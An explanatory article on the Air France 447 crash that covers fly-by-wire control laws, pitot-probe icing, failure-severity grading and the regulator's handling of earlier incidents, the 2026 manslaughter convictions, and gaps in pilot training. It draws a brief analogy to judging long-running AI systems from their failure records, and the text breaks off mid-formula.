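# Air France 447 and the failures that appeared after decades of fly-by-wire flight

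## How fly-by-wire airliners are flown and certified

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs go to computers, which calculate how to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. On earlier airliners, cables and hydraulics linked the control column to these surfaces. Concorde had an analogue electrical version of fly-by-wire in the 1970s. The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service in 1988, the larger A330 followed in 1994, and most airliner types now in production use it.

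On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its speed probes, the computers had handed control to the pilots, and the pilots had stalled the aircraft. Fly-by-wire airliners had been in service for 21 years. The accident raises the question of how much people can infer about future failures from a long record with few failures. Operators of AI systems that have run for years now face the same question.

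### Lift, angle of attack and stall

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It can differ greatly from the attitude of the nose. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose slightly up has a very large angle of attack, because the air meets the wing from below. Lift depends on the square of the speed and on a lift coefficient, Cl, which changes with the angle of attack. As the angle grows, Cl rises to a maximum and then falls. Beyond that maximum the wing stalls, at any nose attitude, and pulling the nose up further deepens the stall. To recover, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack, which usually means lowering the nose and losing height.

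BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the work of the French accident investigation agency, gives the balance of forces in level flight as

m·g = K·Ps·Cl·M²

Here m·g is the aircraft's weight, Ps the pressure of the surrounding air, M the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and K a constant for the aircraft. The weight hardly changes from minute to minute, so if M falls at a constant height, Cl has to rise. Slowing from Mach 0.80 to Mach 0.70 requires about 31 per cent more Cl, which the wing can produce only at a larger angle of attack. Climbing also increases the Cl required, because Ps falls with height.

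An airliner in cruise flies fairly close to the stall. At Mach 0.8, according to the BEA, an A330's normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, a margin of some 40 knots. One degree corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise and 5 knots near the ground, where pilots did most of their stall practice. At high Mach numbers, the airframe begins to shake as the wing nears its limit. This shaking, called buffet, can grow violent before the lift coefficient reaches its maximum.

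### Airspeed from two pressures

The A330's displays do not show the pilots the angle of attack. Pilots judge their margin mainly by airspeed, which the aircraft has to compute from two pressures. A pitot probe, a heated tube that faces forward, measures total pressure (Pt): the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure from the aircraft's motion through it. Sensors elsewhere on the fuselage measure the surrounding, or static, pressure (Ps) alone. Below the speed of sound the two give the Mach number through a textbook relation:

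Pt/Ps = (1 + 0.2·M²)^3.5

At Mach 0.8, total pressure is about 1.52 times static pressure. If something blocks the probe, the total pressure it measures drops towards the static value, and the computed speed drops with it. The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at a constant speed at 35,000 feet. A blocked probe makes the measured pressure ratio fall from 1.52 to about 1.06, and the indicated Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The display shows 97 knots instead of the correct 272, and the altimeter reads about 300 feet low because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure.

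An A330 carries three pitot probes and six static sensors, which feed three separate speed calculations. The flight control computers normally use the median of the three results. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also differ too much, they reject both and change how the aircraft responds to the pilot. Using the median works well when one probe is faulty, but it helps little if two or three ice up together and give similar wrong answers. A separate check therefore looks for a fall of more than 30 knots within one second in the speed the computers are using.

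Pilots have a set procedure for unreliable airspeed, when the displayed speeds disagree or are wrong. They switch off the automatic systems and set a nose attitude and engine thrust that they know will keep the aircraft flying safely, then work out which readings are false.

### From the sidestick to the control surfaces

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat. On the A330, three primary and two secondary computers receive its signals and calculate the position of each control surface using a rule called a control law. In ordinary flight, under normal law, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor rather than a position for the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, and people on board feel it as more or less than their usual weight. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. With the stick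 at rest, the computers hold the load factor near one and the aircraft more or less keeps to its path.

Normal law also includes envelope protection, which stops the aircraft from exceeding limits of attitude, load, speed and angle of attack. A pilot who holds the stick fully back under normal law cannot stall the aircraft. If thrust is too low to stay level, the aircraft descends with its angle of attack still below the stalling angle.

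When the computers lose data or equipment that normal law needs, they switch to one of two main versions of alternate law or to direct law.

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Protection | Pitch trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Attitude, load, speed and angle of attack | Automatic |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Load, with some reduced speed protection; none for angle of attack | Automatic |
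| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Surfaces directly | Load, sometimes with reduced speed protection; none for angle of attack | Automatic |
| Direct | Surfaces directly | Surfaces directly | None | By hand |

The most important change here is the loss of angle-of-attack protection. In alternate and direct law, a stall warning replaces it, and the pilot has to react when a synthetic voice calls "STALL, STALL", followed by a chirping sound. The warning depends on valid angle-of-attack readings, and the system treats all of these as invalid if the three measured speeds fall below 60 knots. The designers chose this limit to prevent false alarms when the airflow is too weak for the sensors.

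A crew cannot easily tell exactly which protections they have lost. The warning display reads "PROT LOST" for every version of alternate law, even though load protection remains. When the computers have rejected all three speeds, the speed scale also loses its markers for the limit speeds. The BEA notes that a red flag beside the scale is then the only explicit sign of which version the aircraft is in.

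Automatic trim makes the loss of protection harder to feel. An airliner's tail has elevators for quick movements and a larger horizontal stabiliser that pivots slowly. When the aircraft needs a lasting nose-up or nose-down force, the computers turn the stabiliser until the elevators can return towards their middle position, so the pilot does not have to trim the aircraft or hold the stick against a load. In direct law automatic trim stops, and the pilot turns a trim wheel instead. In alternate law it normally continues, so a long nose-up input can leave the stabiliser set nose-up.

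On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds height while losing speed has to pull back harder and harder, which warns the pilot. An A330 in alternate law gives no such cue. If thrust is too low, the computers keep raising the angle of attack to hold the load factor, and the aircraft can stall without anyone touching the stick. Certification authorities had accepted this behaviour because envelope protection made it harmless, but it persists in alternate law, where the stall protection is lost. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall on Flight 447.

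### How authorities grade failures

Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that each kind of failure is rare in proportion to the harm it could do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration issued with its revised rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), describes the current American version of this requirement. The European rules that governed the A330 used the same four levels of severity, but called the "hazardous" level "critical".

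| Grade | Effect | How often it may happen | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or significant extra work | Several times across many aircraft of the type | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a crew too stretched to perform reliably | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | About 1 in 10 million or less |
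| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the whole fleet | About 1 in a billion or less |

A failure's grade therefore also sets how often it may happen. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, a failure graded major could happen ten times a year without exceeding its limit, while one graded catastrophic could happen only about once in a thousand years. Moving a failure up or down one grade changes the permitted frequency a hundredfold, so it matters a good deal how engineers judge its effects.

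No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so three instruments that one cause can disable together do not count as three layers of defence.

The guidance treats pilots differently from components. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. Engineers must instead check that pilots will recognise a failure and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time. If the signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that pilots will respond correctly. This matters for Flight 447 because Airbus had classified a sudden loss of speed readings as major on the understanding that crews trained for it.

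Nobody has confirmed the one-in-a-billion figure by counting failures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) puts the total number of flights by fly-by-wire jets up to the end of 2025 at about 293 million. At two to three hours per flight, that is between 590 and 880 million flight hours for all types combined. The figure for any one failure therefore has to come from analysis, which the FAA openly says has limits. Manufacturers only have to consider outside conditions, such as weather, up to the severity set by standards and precedent. Testing every state of a highly integrated system may be impossible, so manufacturers rely on disciplined design and checking to catch mistakes.

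### Early accidents and the record since

The A320 had three fatal accidents in its first four years. In June 1988, weeks after the type entered service, an Air France A320 made a low, slow pass at an air show at Habsheim in eastern France and flew into trees beyond the runway, killing three of the 136 people on board. In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 approaching Bangalore with its engines at idle came down short of the runway, killing 92 of 146. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of 96. The investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, since the same dial set both. The official inquiries did not trace any of the three accidents to a failure of the flight controls, and focused on the crews' decisions and, for Bangalore and Strasbourg,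 their understanding of what the automatic systems were doing. One would expect people to have this kind of trouble while they are still learning to use a new technology.

Fly-by-wire airliners have since had a good safety record. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The third introduced electronic cockpit displays in 1980, and the fourth introduced fly-by-wire in 1988. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation aircraft had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fly-by-wire aircraft had 0.04. For hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair, the rates were 0.44 and 0.10. The second generation's fatal accident rate was still 1.11 when those aircraft had become too rare for Airbus to plot. Fly-by-wire types made 59 per cent of all the flights counted in 2025, so their low rates are based on a large number of flights.

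Airbus built most of these aircraft, and some of its counting rules make the newer generation's record look better. Airbus leaves out suicide, sabotage and military action. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would probably add less than 0.01 to the fly-by-wire rate. Airbus counts the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, as third-generation. Older aircraft are worth less, so the same damage is more likely to make them a hull loss. These effects seem too small to reverse the order. It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to fly-by-wire, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways.

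The strongest evidence for envelope protection is the lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, which it is designed to prevent. Since 1958, that rate has been 91 per cent lower in the fly-by-wire generation than in the one before. Airbus counts no such accidents in the last ten years, but that period excludes both Flight 447 and AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320 lost in December 2014.

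newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives the airline trade association's wider, industry-wide count, which includes the 787 crash. In 2025 there were 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights. Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people died. The overall accident rate fell to 1.32 per million flights from 1.42 the year before, while deaths rose from 244. A single large accident can greatly change a year's death toll, even when the accident rate, the usual measure of safety, improves.

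### What makes a failure late

A late-appearing failure is a failure mode that first appears, or first does serious harm, after long service. The delay can arise in three ways, and the record should be interpreted differently for each.

Sometimes a redesigned part, a software update or wear introduces a new fault. The trouble-free years before the change are then poor evidence about the aircraft's current condition.

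Sometimes the fault has been in the design since the first delivery but does harm only under a combination of conditions that no flight has yet met. The aircraft's clean record is then accurate, but only for the conditions in which it has flown.

Sometimes people already knew of the fault, but it had done no serious harm. Crews had reported it, engineers had looked into it, and each flight had landed safely. Accident counts don't include such events, though incident files may contain a great deal of evidence about them. The blocked speed probes of Flight 447 are an example, since crews had reported such blockages for years.

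Certification engineers use "latent failure" in a slightly different sense from any of these. For the FAA, it is a failure that nobody detects when it occurs, such as a backup pump that has stopped working. It can be present on an aircraft's first day in service, and a routine check may find it the next morning. Lateness depends on how much use came before the harm, which varies with where one starts counting. When Air France 447 crashed in June 2009, fly-by-wire had been in airline service for 21 years and the A330 for 15. The aircraft itself had been flying for four years and had logged 18,870 hours.

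## Why the speed probes iced up, and how the incidents were judged

The pitot probes on Flight 447 met every certification requirement, and investigators found no fault in the computers that controlled their heating. The probes still iced up because the required tests did not cover the kind of ice they encountered. Airbus and the regulators had examined earlier blockages on the A330 and the related A340, and judged that the aircraft could keep flying with the same probes.

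### How ice crystals block a heated probe

Icing on aircraft usually comes from supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0°C and freezes when an aircraft hits it. This ice builds up on the outside, where heaters can melt it. Ice crystals are already frozen, and according to the BEA, they bounce off the nose of a probe and leave no visible ice there, but some enter the opening with the air.

Inside the tube, the heating element melts the crystals and the water drains through small purge holes. If crystals arrive faster than the probe can melt and drain them, they build up and form a barrier, and the computed speed falls. When the aircraft reaches air with fewer crystals, the heater clears the ice and the reading returns to normal, usually within a minute or two. A mechanic who inspects the probe after landing may therefore find no trace of the problem.

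Each of the A330's three probes has its own heating controller, but they all fly through the same cloud, so two or three are quite likely to ice up together.

The BEA studied 13 losses of airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s at five airlines. All happened between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, in turbulent, unstable air with strong rising currents. In twelve, the outside temperature was below -40°C. Some speed readings dropped in short spikes, while others fell and stayed low, in one case for three minutes and twenty seconds. The crews had seen no significant radar echoes on their chosen path, though they had noticed active storm cells nearby or lower down. Avoiding the storms that showed on radar was therefore not enough to avoid ice crystals. The recorded air temperature also jumped, usually by 10 to 20 degrees. In some cases the jump began before the speed readings went wrong, which could have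 given crews a little warning if they had been taught to look for it.

### What the certification tests left out

European rules required manufacturers to protect probes against the icing conditions in a standard called Appendix C, which describes two kinds of cloud containing supercooled water. The first is 17.4 nautical miles long and holds little water, at heights up to 22,000 feet and temperatures down to -30°C. The second is 2.6 nautical miles long and holds much more water, at heights up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to -40°C. An A330 cruising at about 460 knots through the air would cross the first in a little over two minutes and the second in 20 seconds. Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet, well above both height limits. The BEA found that most of the reported losses of airspeed readings in cruise had happened outside the Appendix C limits.

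Airbus tested its probes more severely than the law required. Its programme had 26 test conditions, ten of which covered Appendix C. For those ten, engineers ran the heater at 106 volts instead of 115, which cuts the heat by about 15 per cent if the element's resistance stays the same. They also raised the water concentration to three to four times the required value, partly to allow for airflow around the fuselage. The other 16 conditions came from a French military standard and an Airbus specification, developed from 1995 onwards, that included ice crystals, crystals mixed with supercooled water, and rain.

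For its tests with ice crystals, Airbus chose a diameter of one millimetre, a value the BEA calls hypothetical. Scientists had a poor understanding of the composition of clouds above 30,000 feet, including the size and density of the crystals and where supercooled water gave way to ice. The engineers could add a safety margin to the amount of ice, but they had no good way of knowing whether crystals of that size were a more or less severe test of the probe than natural ones.

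Wind tunnels also limited the tests. If a tunnel cannot reach the required speed, engineers raise the water concentration so that the same amount of water reaches the probe. A tunnel that reaches 161 metres per second instead of 190 needs about 18 per cent more water in each cubic metre of air, and the test must be run warmer to keep the temperature at the probe the same. Authorities around the world accept this method, but the BEA notes that no tunnel could reproduce everything a crew might meet. A probe could therefore pass all 26 tests and still have an unknown margin against high-altitude ice crystals.

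### The probes and their replacements

The A330 first flew with probes made by the American company Goodrich. Airlines reported fluctuating or missing speeds, and in August 2001 the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) issued an airworthiness directive that legally required airlines to remove this model by the end of 2003. The DGAC had already identified ice crystals, water or both as the most likely cause. Airlines could choose between a newer Goodrich model and one from the French company Thales. Both met the stricter Airbus specification.

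| Probe | Certified on the A330 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodrich 0851GR | Original equipment | The DGAC ordered its removal by the end of 2003 |
| Goodrich 0851HL | November 1996 | Approved replacement in 2001, and the main probe after the accident |
| Thales C16195AA | April 1998 | Approved replacement in 2001; on board Flight 447; banned from the A330 and A340 after the accident |
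| Thales C16195BA | April 2007 | Recommended by Airbus in 2007; limited to one of the three positions after the accident |

Thales had begun developing the C16195BA in 2005 to solve a different problem, water entering A320 probes during heavy rain at low altitude. In September 2007 Airbus published an optional service bulletin recommending it as a replacement for the C16195AA on the A330, citing better performance in both heavy water and severe icing. Airbus removed the icing claim from the bulletin in November 2008. In February 2009 Thales compared the two models in icing more extreme than the specification required and found that the newer one did better, though the wind tunnel could not recreate all real conditions.

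Air France received its first A330s in December 2001, fitted with C16195AA probes. When the 2007 bulletin came out, the airline's long-haul fleet had shown no problem of this type, so it decided to install the newer model only when an old probe failed. Its first loss of airspeed readings at high altitude came in May 2008. By the end of October, crews had filed seven reports of such losses, three of them in August.

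Air France asked Airbus about the cause of the incidents in September and October. Airbus replied that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes, that the C16195BA was unlikely to help, and that nothing could remove the risk completely. In November Air France suggested switching to Goodrich probes, which seemed more reliable, and Airbus agreed to look into it. After two more incidents in March 2009, Air France asked for a definitive solution. On 15 April Airbus passed on the Thales results and offered an in-service trial of the C16195BA. Air France chose instead to replace every probe on its A330s and A340s. The first batch arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed two days later still had the old probes.

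Earlier delivery might not have prevented the accident. After the crash, the European regulator allowed no more than one C16195BA on each aircraft, which suggests that it did not trust the model to protect all three speed readings. Most aircraft ended up carrying the Goodrich probe, which Air France had asked about in November.

### What reached the regulator

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took over responsibility for the continuing safety of Airbus types from the DGAC in September 2003, although DGAC staff continued to do part of the work until November 2005. When EASA received the A330 files, it learned of one loss of speed readings in cruise from 2003. It then heard of no other case on the A330 or A340 for almost three years.

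Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 other incidents in cruise to Airbus in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes. Airbus analysed each one and concluded that the systems had worked as designed. It kept the failure's severity rating at "major", and under procedures that EASA had approved, manufacturers could close such cases without notifying the agency. Manufacturers had to report only events that might lead to an "unsafe condition", such as a large loss of safety margin or a workload so high that the crew could not be relied on. The "major" rating therefore limited the evidence EASA received that might have led it to question that rating.

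Air Caraïbes, a small airline, had lost speed readings on two of its A330s and decided to replace all its C16195AA probes. Its director wrote to ask the DGAC for its position. On 17 September 2008 the DGAC forwarded the letter to EASA and asked whether EASA planned to make the replacement mandatory.

EASA put the subject on the agenda of a regular meeting with Airbus on 10 and 11 December 2008. Airbus presented 17 cases of temporarily blocked probes on A330s and A340s between 2003 and 2008. Nine had occurred in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the sudden increase. It argued that the recent events had brought no new information and that the fleet remained airworthy. Replacing the probes remained a recommendation. Airbus had already withdrawn its claim that the new probe helped against ice, so EASA had little reason to see it as a remedy.

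Airbus and EASA met again in March 2009. Airbus reported no new cases, and EASA asked it to review their frequency once a year. On 30 March, EASA told the DGAC that the events were still major, that the increase was still unexplained, and that the situation did not require a compulsory change of probes.

### Could the increase have been chance?

Seventeen events are few, and small counts can bunch together by luck. Suppose that the blockages were independent and that each was equally likely to fall in any of the six years from 2003 to 2008. One would expect about three of them in 2008. The binomial formula gives the probability of nine or more:

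P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(17, k)·(1/6)^k·(5/6)^(17−k), summed from k = 9 to 17, ≈ 0.0007

This probability is about 0.07 per cent if 2008 had one sixth of the flying in those six years. But the fleet was growing, so 2008 probably had more. With an assumed share of 22 per cent, the probability rises to about 0.5 per cent. It would reach 5 per cent only if 2008 had about 31 per cent of the flying, nearly twice an equal share.

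The year 2008 was singled out after seeing the data, and nine events in 2005 would have looked just as striking. A fairer test is how often at least one of the six years would contain nine or more of the 17 events. No two years can both do so, so the probabilities for the six years can be added. The total is 0.4 per cent if exposure was equal each year, and about 0.7 per cent if 2008 had 22 per cent of the exposure and the other years shared the rest equally, so a constant rate still looks unlikely.

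The weaker assumption is that the incidents were independent. Air France crews alone made seven reports in 2008, which may well be most of Airbus's nine. One airline's aircraft share routes, seasons, maintenance and probe models, so their incidents can cluster even if the worldwide rate has not changed. Such clustering makes nine incidents in one year more likely than the formula implies.

Reporting may also have changed. Air France began sending these events to Airbus in July 2008, and crews who have heard of a problem are more likely to write it up. But after the accident, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six incidents for which no crew had filed a safety report, in addition to the nine that crews had reported between May 2008 and March 2009. Crews had therefore not reported 40 per cent of the 15 known incidents.

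The test is therefore good evidence that the rate of reported blockages had risen. It cannot show whether blockages became more common or were only reported more often, nor can it identify a cause. Incidents from early 2009 add a little evidence because they came after the December list. Airbus learned of three between January and March. At the average rate of the previous six years, three or more would occur in a quarter about 3.5 per cent of the time. Two of the three happened at Air France at the end of March, after the meeting at which Airbus had reported no new cases.

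EASA noticed the increase and asked for an annual review, which was a reasonable but slow way to measure a trend. At the 2008 rate, about nine more crews would have lost their airspeed readings before the next review.

### Why the failure stayed "major"

Whether nine events a year was too many depended almost entirely on how severe the failure was graded. A major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The aircraft lost on Flight 447 had flown about 4,600 hours a year, and at that pace 200 aircraft would fly enough hours to make nine major failures a year acceptable. The A330 and A340 fleet was much larger than that, so the rate could rise a lot and still stay within the limit, as long as the failure really was major. A hazardous failure is limited to one in 10 million hours, so nine a year would be acceptable only in a fleet of nearly 20,000 aircraft.

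Airbus had based that grade on service experience and the existence of a crew procedure with a training programme. Between 1999 and 2001, after earlier incidents and simulator tests, the DGAC had required changes to the procedure, including steps that pilots learned by heart. It had also ordered the procedure to be put in the flight manual.

The training requirement was looser than this suggests. In 2004 a European board evaluated the A330's training needs and found that the aircraft's failure conditions required no specific training. EASA assumed that crews had basic handling skills and enough training to apply the manual, but when certifying an aircraft it did not check the exercises that airlines gave them. The BEA found no defined method for judging whether a training programme was good enough to support the grade given to a failure.

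In the 13 events the BEA studied, neither the recordings nor the pilots' accounts showed that any crew had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure. The command bars on the attitude display had reappeared, which suggests that nobody had switched them off. Crews often left thrust locked at its previous setting for dozens of seconds rather than quickly adjusting it to the recommended value, and none tried to set the nose attitude of five degrees. Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed, and two of these thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed.

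The crews' choice was defensible. When Air France questioned the procedure in September 2008, Airbus answered that pilots should use the memorised steps only if safety was at risk, and that in cruise it was not. In a wider review of 17 events, some pilots said the procedure's title had put them off, because "unreliable" did not seem to fit speeds they were sure were wrong. Leaving the aircraft mostly alone also worked. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight limits, and apart from deliberate descents their height changed by no more than about 1,000 feet. The BEA simulated the start of the accident sequence and found that, without pilot input, Flight 447 would have rolled gradually, with only small changes in pitch and height.

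Seventeen blockages without an accident are real evidence that the failure did little harm by itself, but much weaker evidence that crews would cope with it reliably. If a failure is allowed once in 100,000 hours and an accident only once in a billion, no more than about one failure in 10,000 can end in an accident. Seventeen blockages are far too few to show this. Even if 16 per cent of blockages led to a crash, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 17.

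A much rougher flight had already shown how pilots might react. On 12 November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick as far back as it would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and the crew pushed the nose down hard. Over four minutes the load factor swung between 1.96 and -0.26, low enough that people on board would have risen against their seat belts. The angle of attack reached 10 degrees, though the aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet. The BEA left this flight out of its 13 cases because it had no report from the crew.

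Crews mentioned a stall warning in seven of the nine Air France reports, and two captains added that the failure could be destabilising because they had to make sense of so much at once. The airline's safety staff interviewed most of the pilots, whose accounts did not suggest an immediate risk. In November 2008 the airline sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note describing six incidents, but without repeating the procedure or saying when to use it.

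The BEA concluded that the airline, Airbus and the authorities had concentrated on making the probes ice up less often. They considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They did not look closely at crews' repeated failure to use the procedure. Whatever the true trend in the number of blockages, the incident files already contained enough evidence before June 2009 to question whether crews would use it.

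### Changes to the icing rules

Investigators first called for different icing criteria in BEA's *Interim Report n°2* in December 2009, before anyone had found the wreckage or the flight recorders. They recommended that EASA study the composition of high-altitude clouds and then revise the certification tests. EASA had already banned the C16195AA probe from the A330 and A340, shortened the interval between probe cleanings, and added a tougher test protocol to its technical standard for pitot tubes.

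In 2010 EASA began a wider revision. In March 2011 it proposed requiring speed probes on new types of large aircraft to work normally in ice crystals and in mixtures of crystals and supercooled water. While preparing the rule, EASA imposed similar conditions on each new type submitted for certification and started a research project to measure how much ice high-altitude clouds contain. EASA and the American FAA adopted ice-crystal requirements for new designs in the following years.

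In December 2010 the agency also told crews not to reconnect the autopilot during a blockage until the speeds had made sense for 30 seconds, because two iced probes can give the same wrong speed and the autopilot may then pitch the aircraft sharply. Two of the 13 crews had reconnected it in that situation.

After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the failure's existing grade of "major". But the BEA wrote that the accident had not supported the assumptions about pilots behind that grade, and that confirming it would take more study of how crews behave in service. A simulator trial is a poor test of those assumptions, because test pilots know that a failure is coming, unlike the pilots of Flight 447.

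### The acquittal and the convictions

The BEA's investigations do not assign blame, so criminal responsibility was a question for the French courts. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed ten days later.

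On 21 May 2026, after a two-month hearing in the autumn of 2025, the Paris appeal court reversed the acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum for the offence, and ordered them to pay costs. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the ruling as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

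In Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues*, the judges set out four faults by Airbus:

- It did not give crews a general message explaining the cause of the failure as soon as the first incidents involving three probes occurred.
- It had not introduced its later stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It underestimated the failure by keeping it at major. The judges held that a hazardous grade would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft, and that the lower grade had kept EASA from ordering changes to the procedure and to training.
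- It delayed passing on information that airlines needed to prepare their pilots.

The judges found Air France at fault because its training had not prepared crews for what happened on Flight 447 and because it had made too little use of what its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. They described each fault as an indirect but certain cause of the accident, and rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused it.

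The court and the investigators largely agree about the missing message. The BEA had found that several computers detected the disagreement between the speeds but displayed only its consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot. The finding about the grade is more open to dispute. EASA knew of 17 blockages by December 2008, reviewed them with Airbus, and still considered the failure major, both before and after the accident, so it is uncertain whether a franker assessment by Airbus would have led EASA to ground anything. But the agency had gone without reports for almost three years because of that same grade, and it relied heavily on Airbus's analysis.

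The finding about information also has evidence on both sides. Between 1998 and 2008, Airbus gave about ten presentations on unreliable airspeed at airline conferences. The last one covered the startling effect of the failure and the risk of stalling at high altitude. But after Air France's first questions in September 2008, Airbus took almost seven months, until April 2009, to tell the airline that the newer Thales probe might help.

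Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews points of law. Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial. At the appeal hearing, however, prosecutors had asked for the maximum fine. Air France noted that judges had twice ruled out its criminal liability, and acknowledged that another appeal would prolong the process for the families. The Court of Cassation does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A lawyer for the families said in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) that a second full retrial is possible if the court finds fault with the verdict.

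## Pilots' manual flying skills, and the AirAsia 8501 crash

When the autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected at 35,000 feet, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and none of the three pilots recognised the stall. A common explanation is that they had relied on automatic systems for so long that they had forgotten how to fly by hand. But they may never have been taught to hand-fly an airliner at that height. More frequent practice would help pilots who have lost the skill, but those who never had it need training that their airline does not yet offer.

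### What the Flight 447 crew had practised

All three pilots held the licences and ratings they needed. The BEA published their flying hours and training records.

| | Captain | Copilot in the left seat | Copilot in the right seat, flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 37 | 32 |
| Total flying hours | 10,988 | 6,547 | 2,936 |
| Hours on type | 1,747 | 4,479 | 807 |
| Hours in the last six months | 346 | 204 | 368 |
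| Landings in the last six months | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Stall exercises in airline training | A300 course in 1990, A320 courses in 1997 and 2001 | A320 course in 1998 | A320 course in 2004 |

The pilots had little recent practice in hand flying. The copilot at the controls had made 18 take-offs and 16 landings in the previous six months. If he hand-flew for ten minutes each time, he did so for less than six of the 368 hours he flew in that period. His colleague in the left seat also had an office job at the airline's operations centre, and had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his rating valid. All of this practice would have been near the ground, since airline pilots hardly ever hand-fly in cruise.

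The pilots of Flight 447 had each done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008-09 training season. The copilot who was at the controls in the accident had done his only four months earlier. But the exercise took place below 10,000 feet, and the instructor made all three speed readings drift together, so no warning message appeared. The crew had to notice that the speed did not match the aircraft's attitude and thrust. On Flight 447 the failure came in cruise, with an alarm and a rapid series of messages. The BEA thought this difference might explain why the pilots said aloud that they had lost their speeds but did not call for the procedure. Air France pilots also told investigators that the exercise caused little or no surprise, because they knew what was coming.

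Stall training had similar gaps. Pilots learned to recover from stalls in light aircraft at the start of their careers and covered the subject again in the A320 course, where they flew at about 10,000 feet, expected the warning and had prepared their response. The courses that qualified A320 pilots for the A330 and A340 covered only the differences between the types, so they did not repeat the exercise. Airbus had placed the stall-warning procedure in a supplementary part of its manual, so airlines did not review it in recurrent training. In another manual, Airbus called training in recovery from unusual attitudes superfluous on aircraft with envelope protection.

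Simulator training could not have filled the whole gap in pilots' manual flying skills. Engineers program simulators with data from flight tests, and test pilots stop increasing the angle of attack when the buffet becomes severe. A simulator of that period could reproduce the first shaking before a stall but did not behave like the real aircraft in a full stall. The pilots and instructor had no indication when the simulation went beyond the flight-test data.

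The two copilots of Air France 447 had never practised hand flying at high altitude. The captain had done a stall exercise at 33,000 feet in 1990 and a session on high-altitude flight in 1997, but he was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He came back about a minute and a half later, when the aircraft was already stalled, and he did not identify the stall either.

The evidence supports the view that the copilots had never been taught to fly by hand in cruise. They had been taught about stalls, but one had last practised them in an airline exercise five years earlier and the other more than ten, so some of that knowledge may have faded. The BEA did not decide between missing training and faded skills. It wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills. An internal Air France review had found that long-haul pilots sometimes handled the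 aircraft poorly, which could be a sign that their skills had eroded. But it found the same of pilots straight from flying school, who had much less skill to lose.

### Knowing why a climb is dangerous

Poor stick technique explains only part of what happened. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet after the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot with a good grasp of high-altitude flight would have known how much speed this would cost. An aircraft's energy per unit of weight is

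h + v²/(2g)

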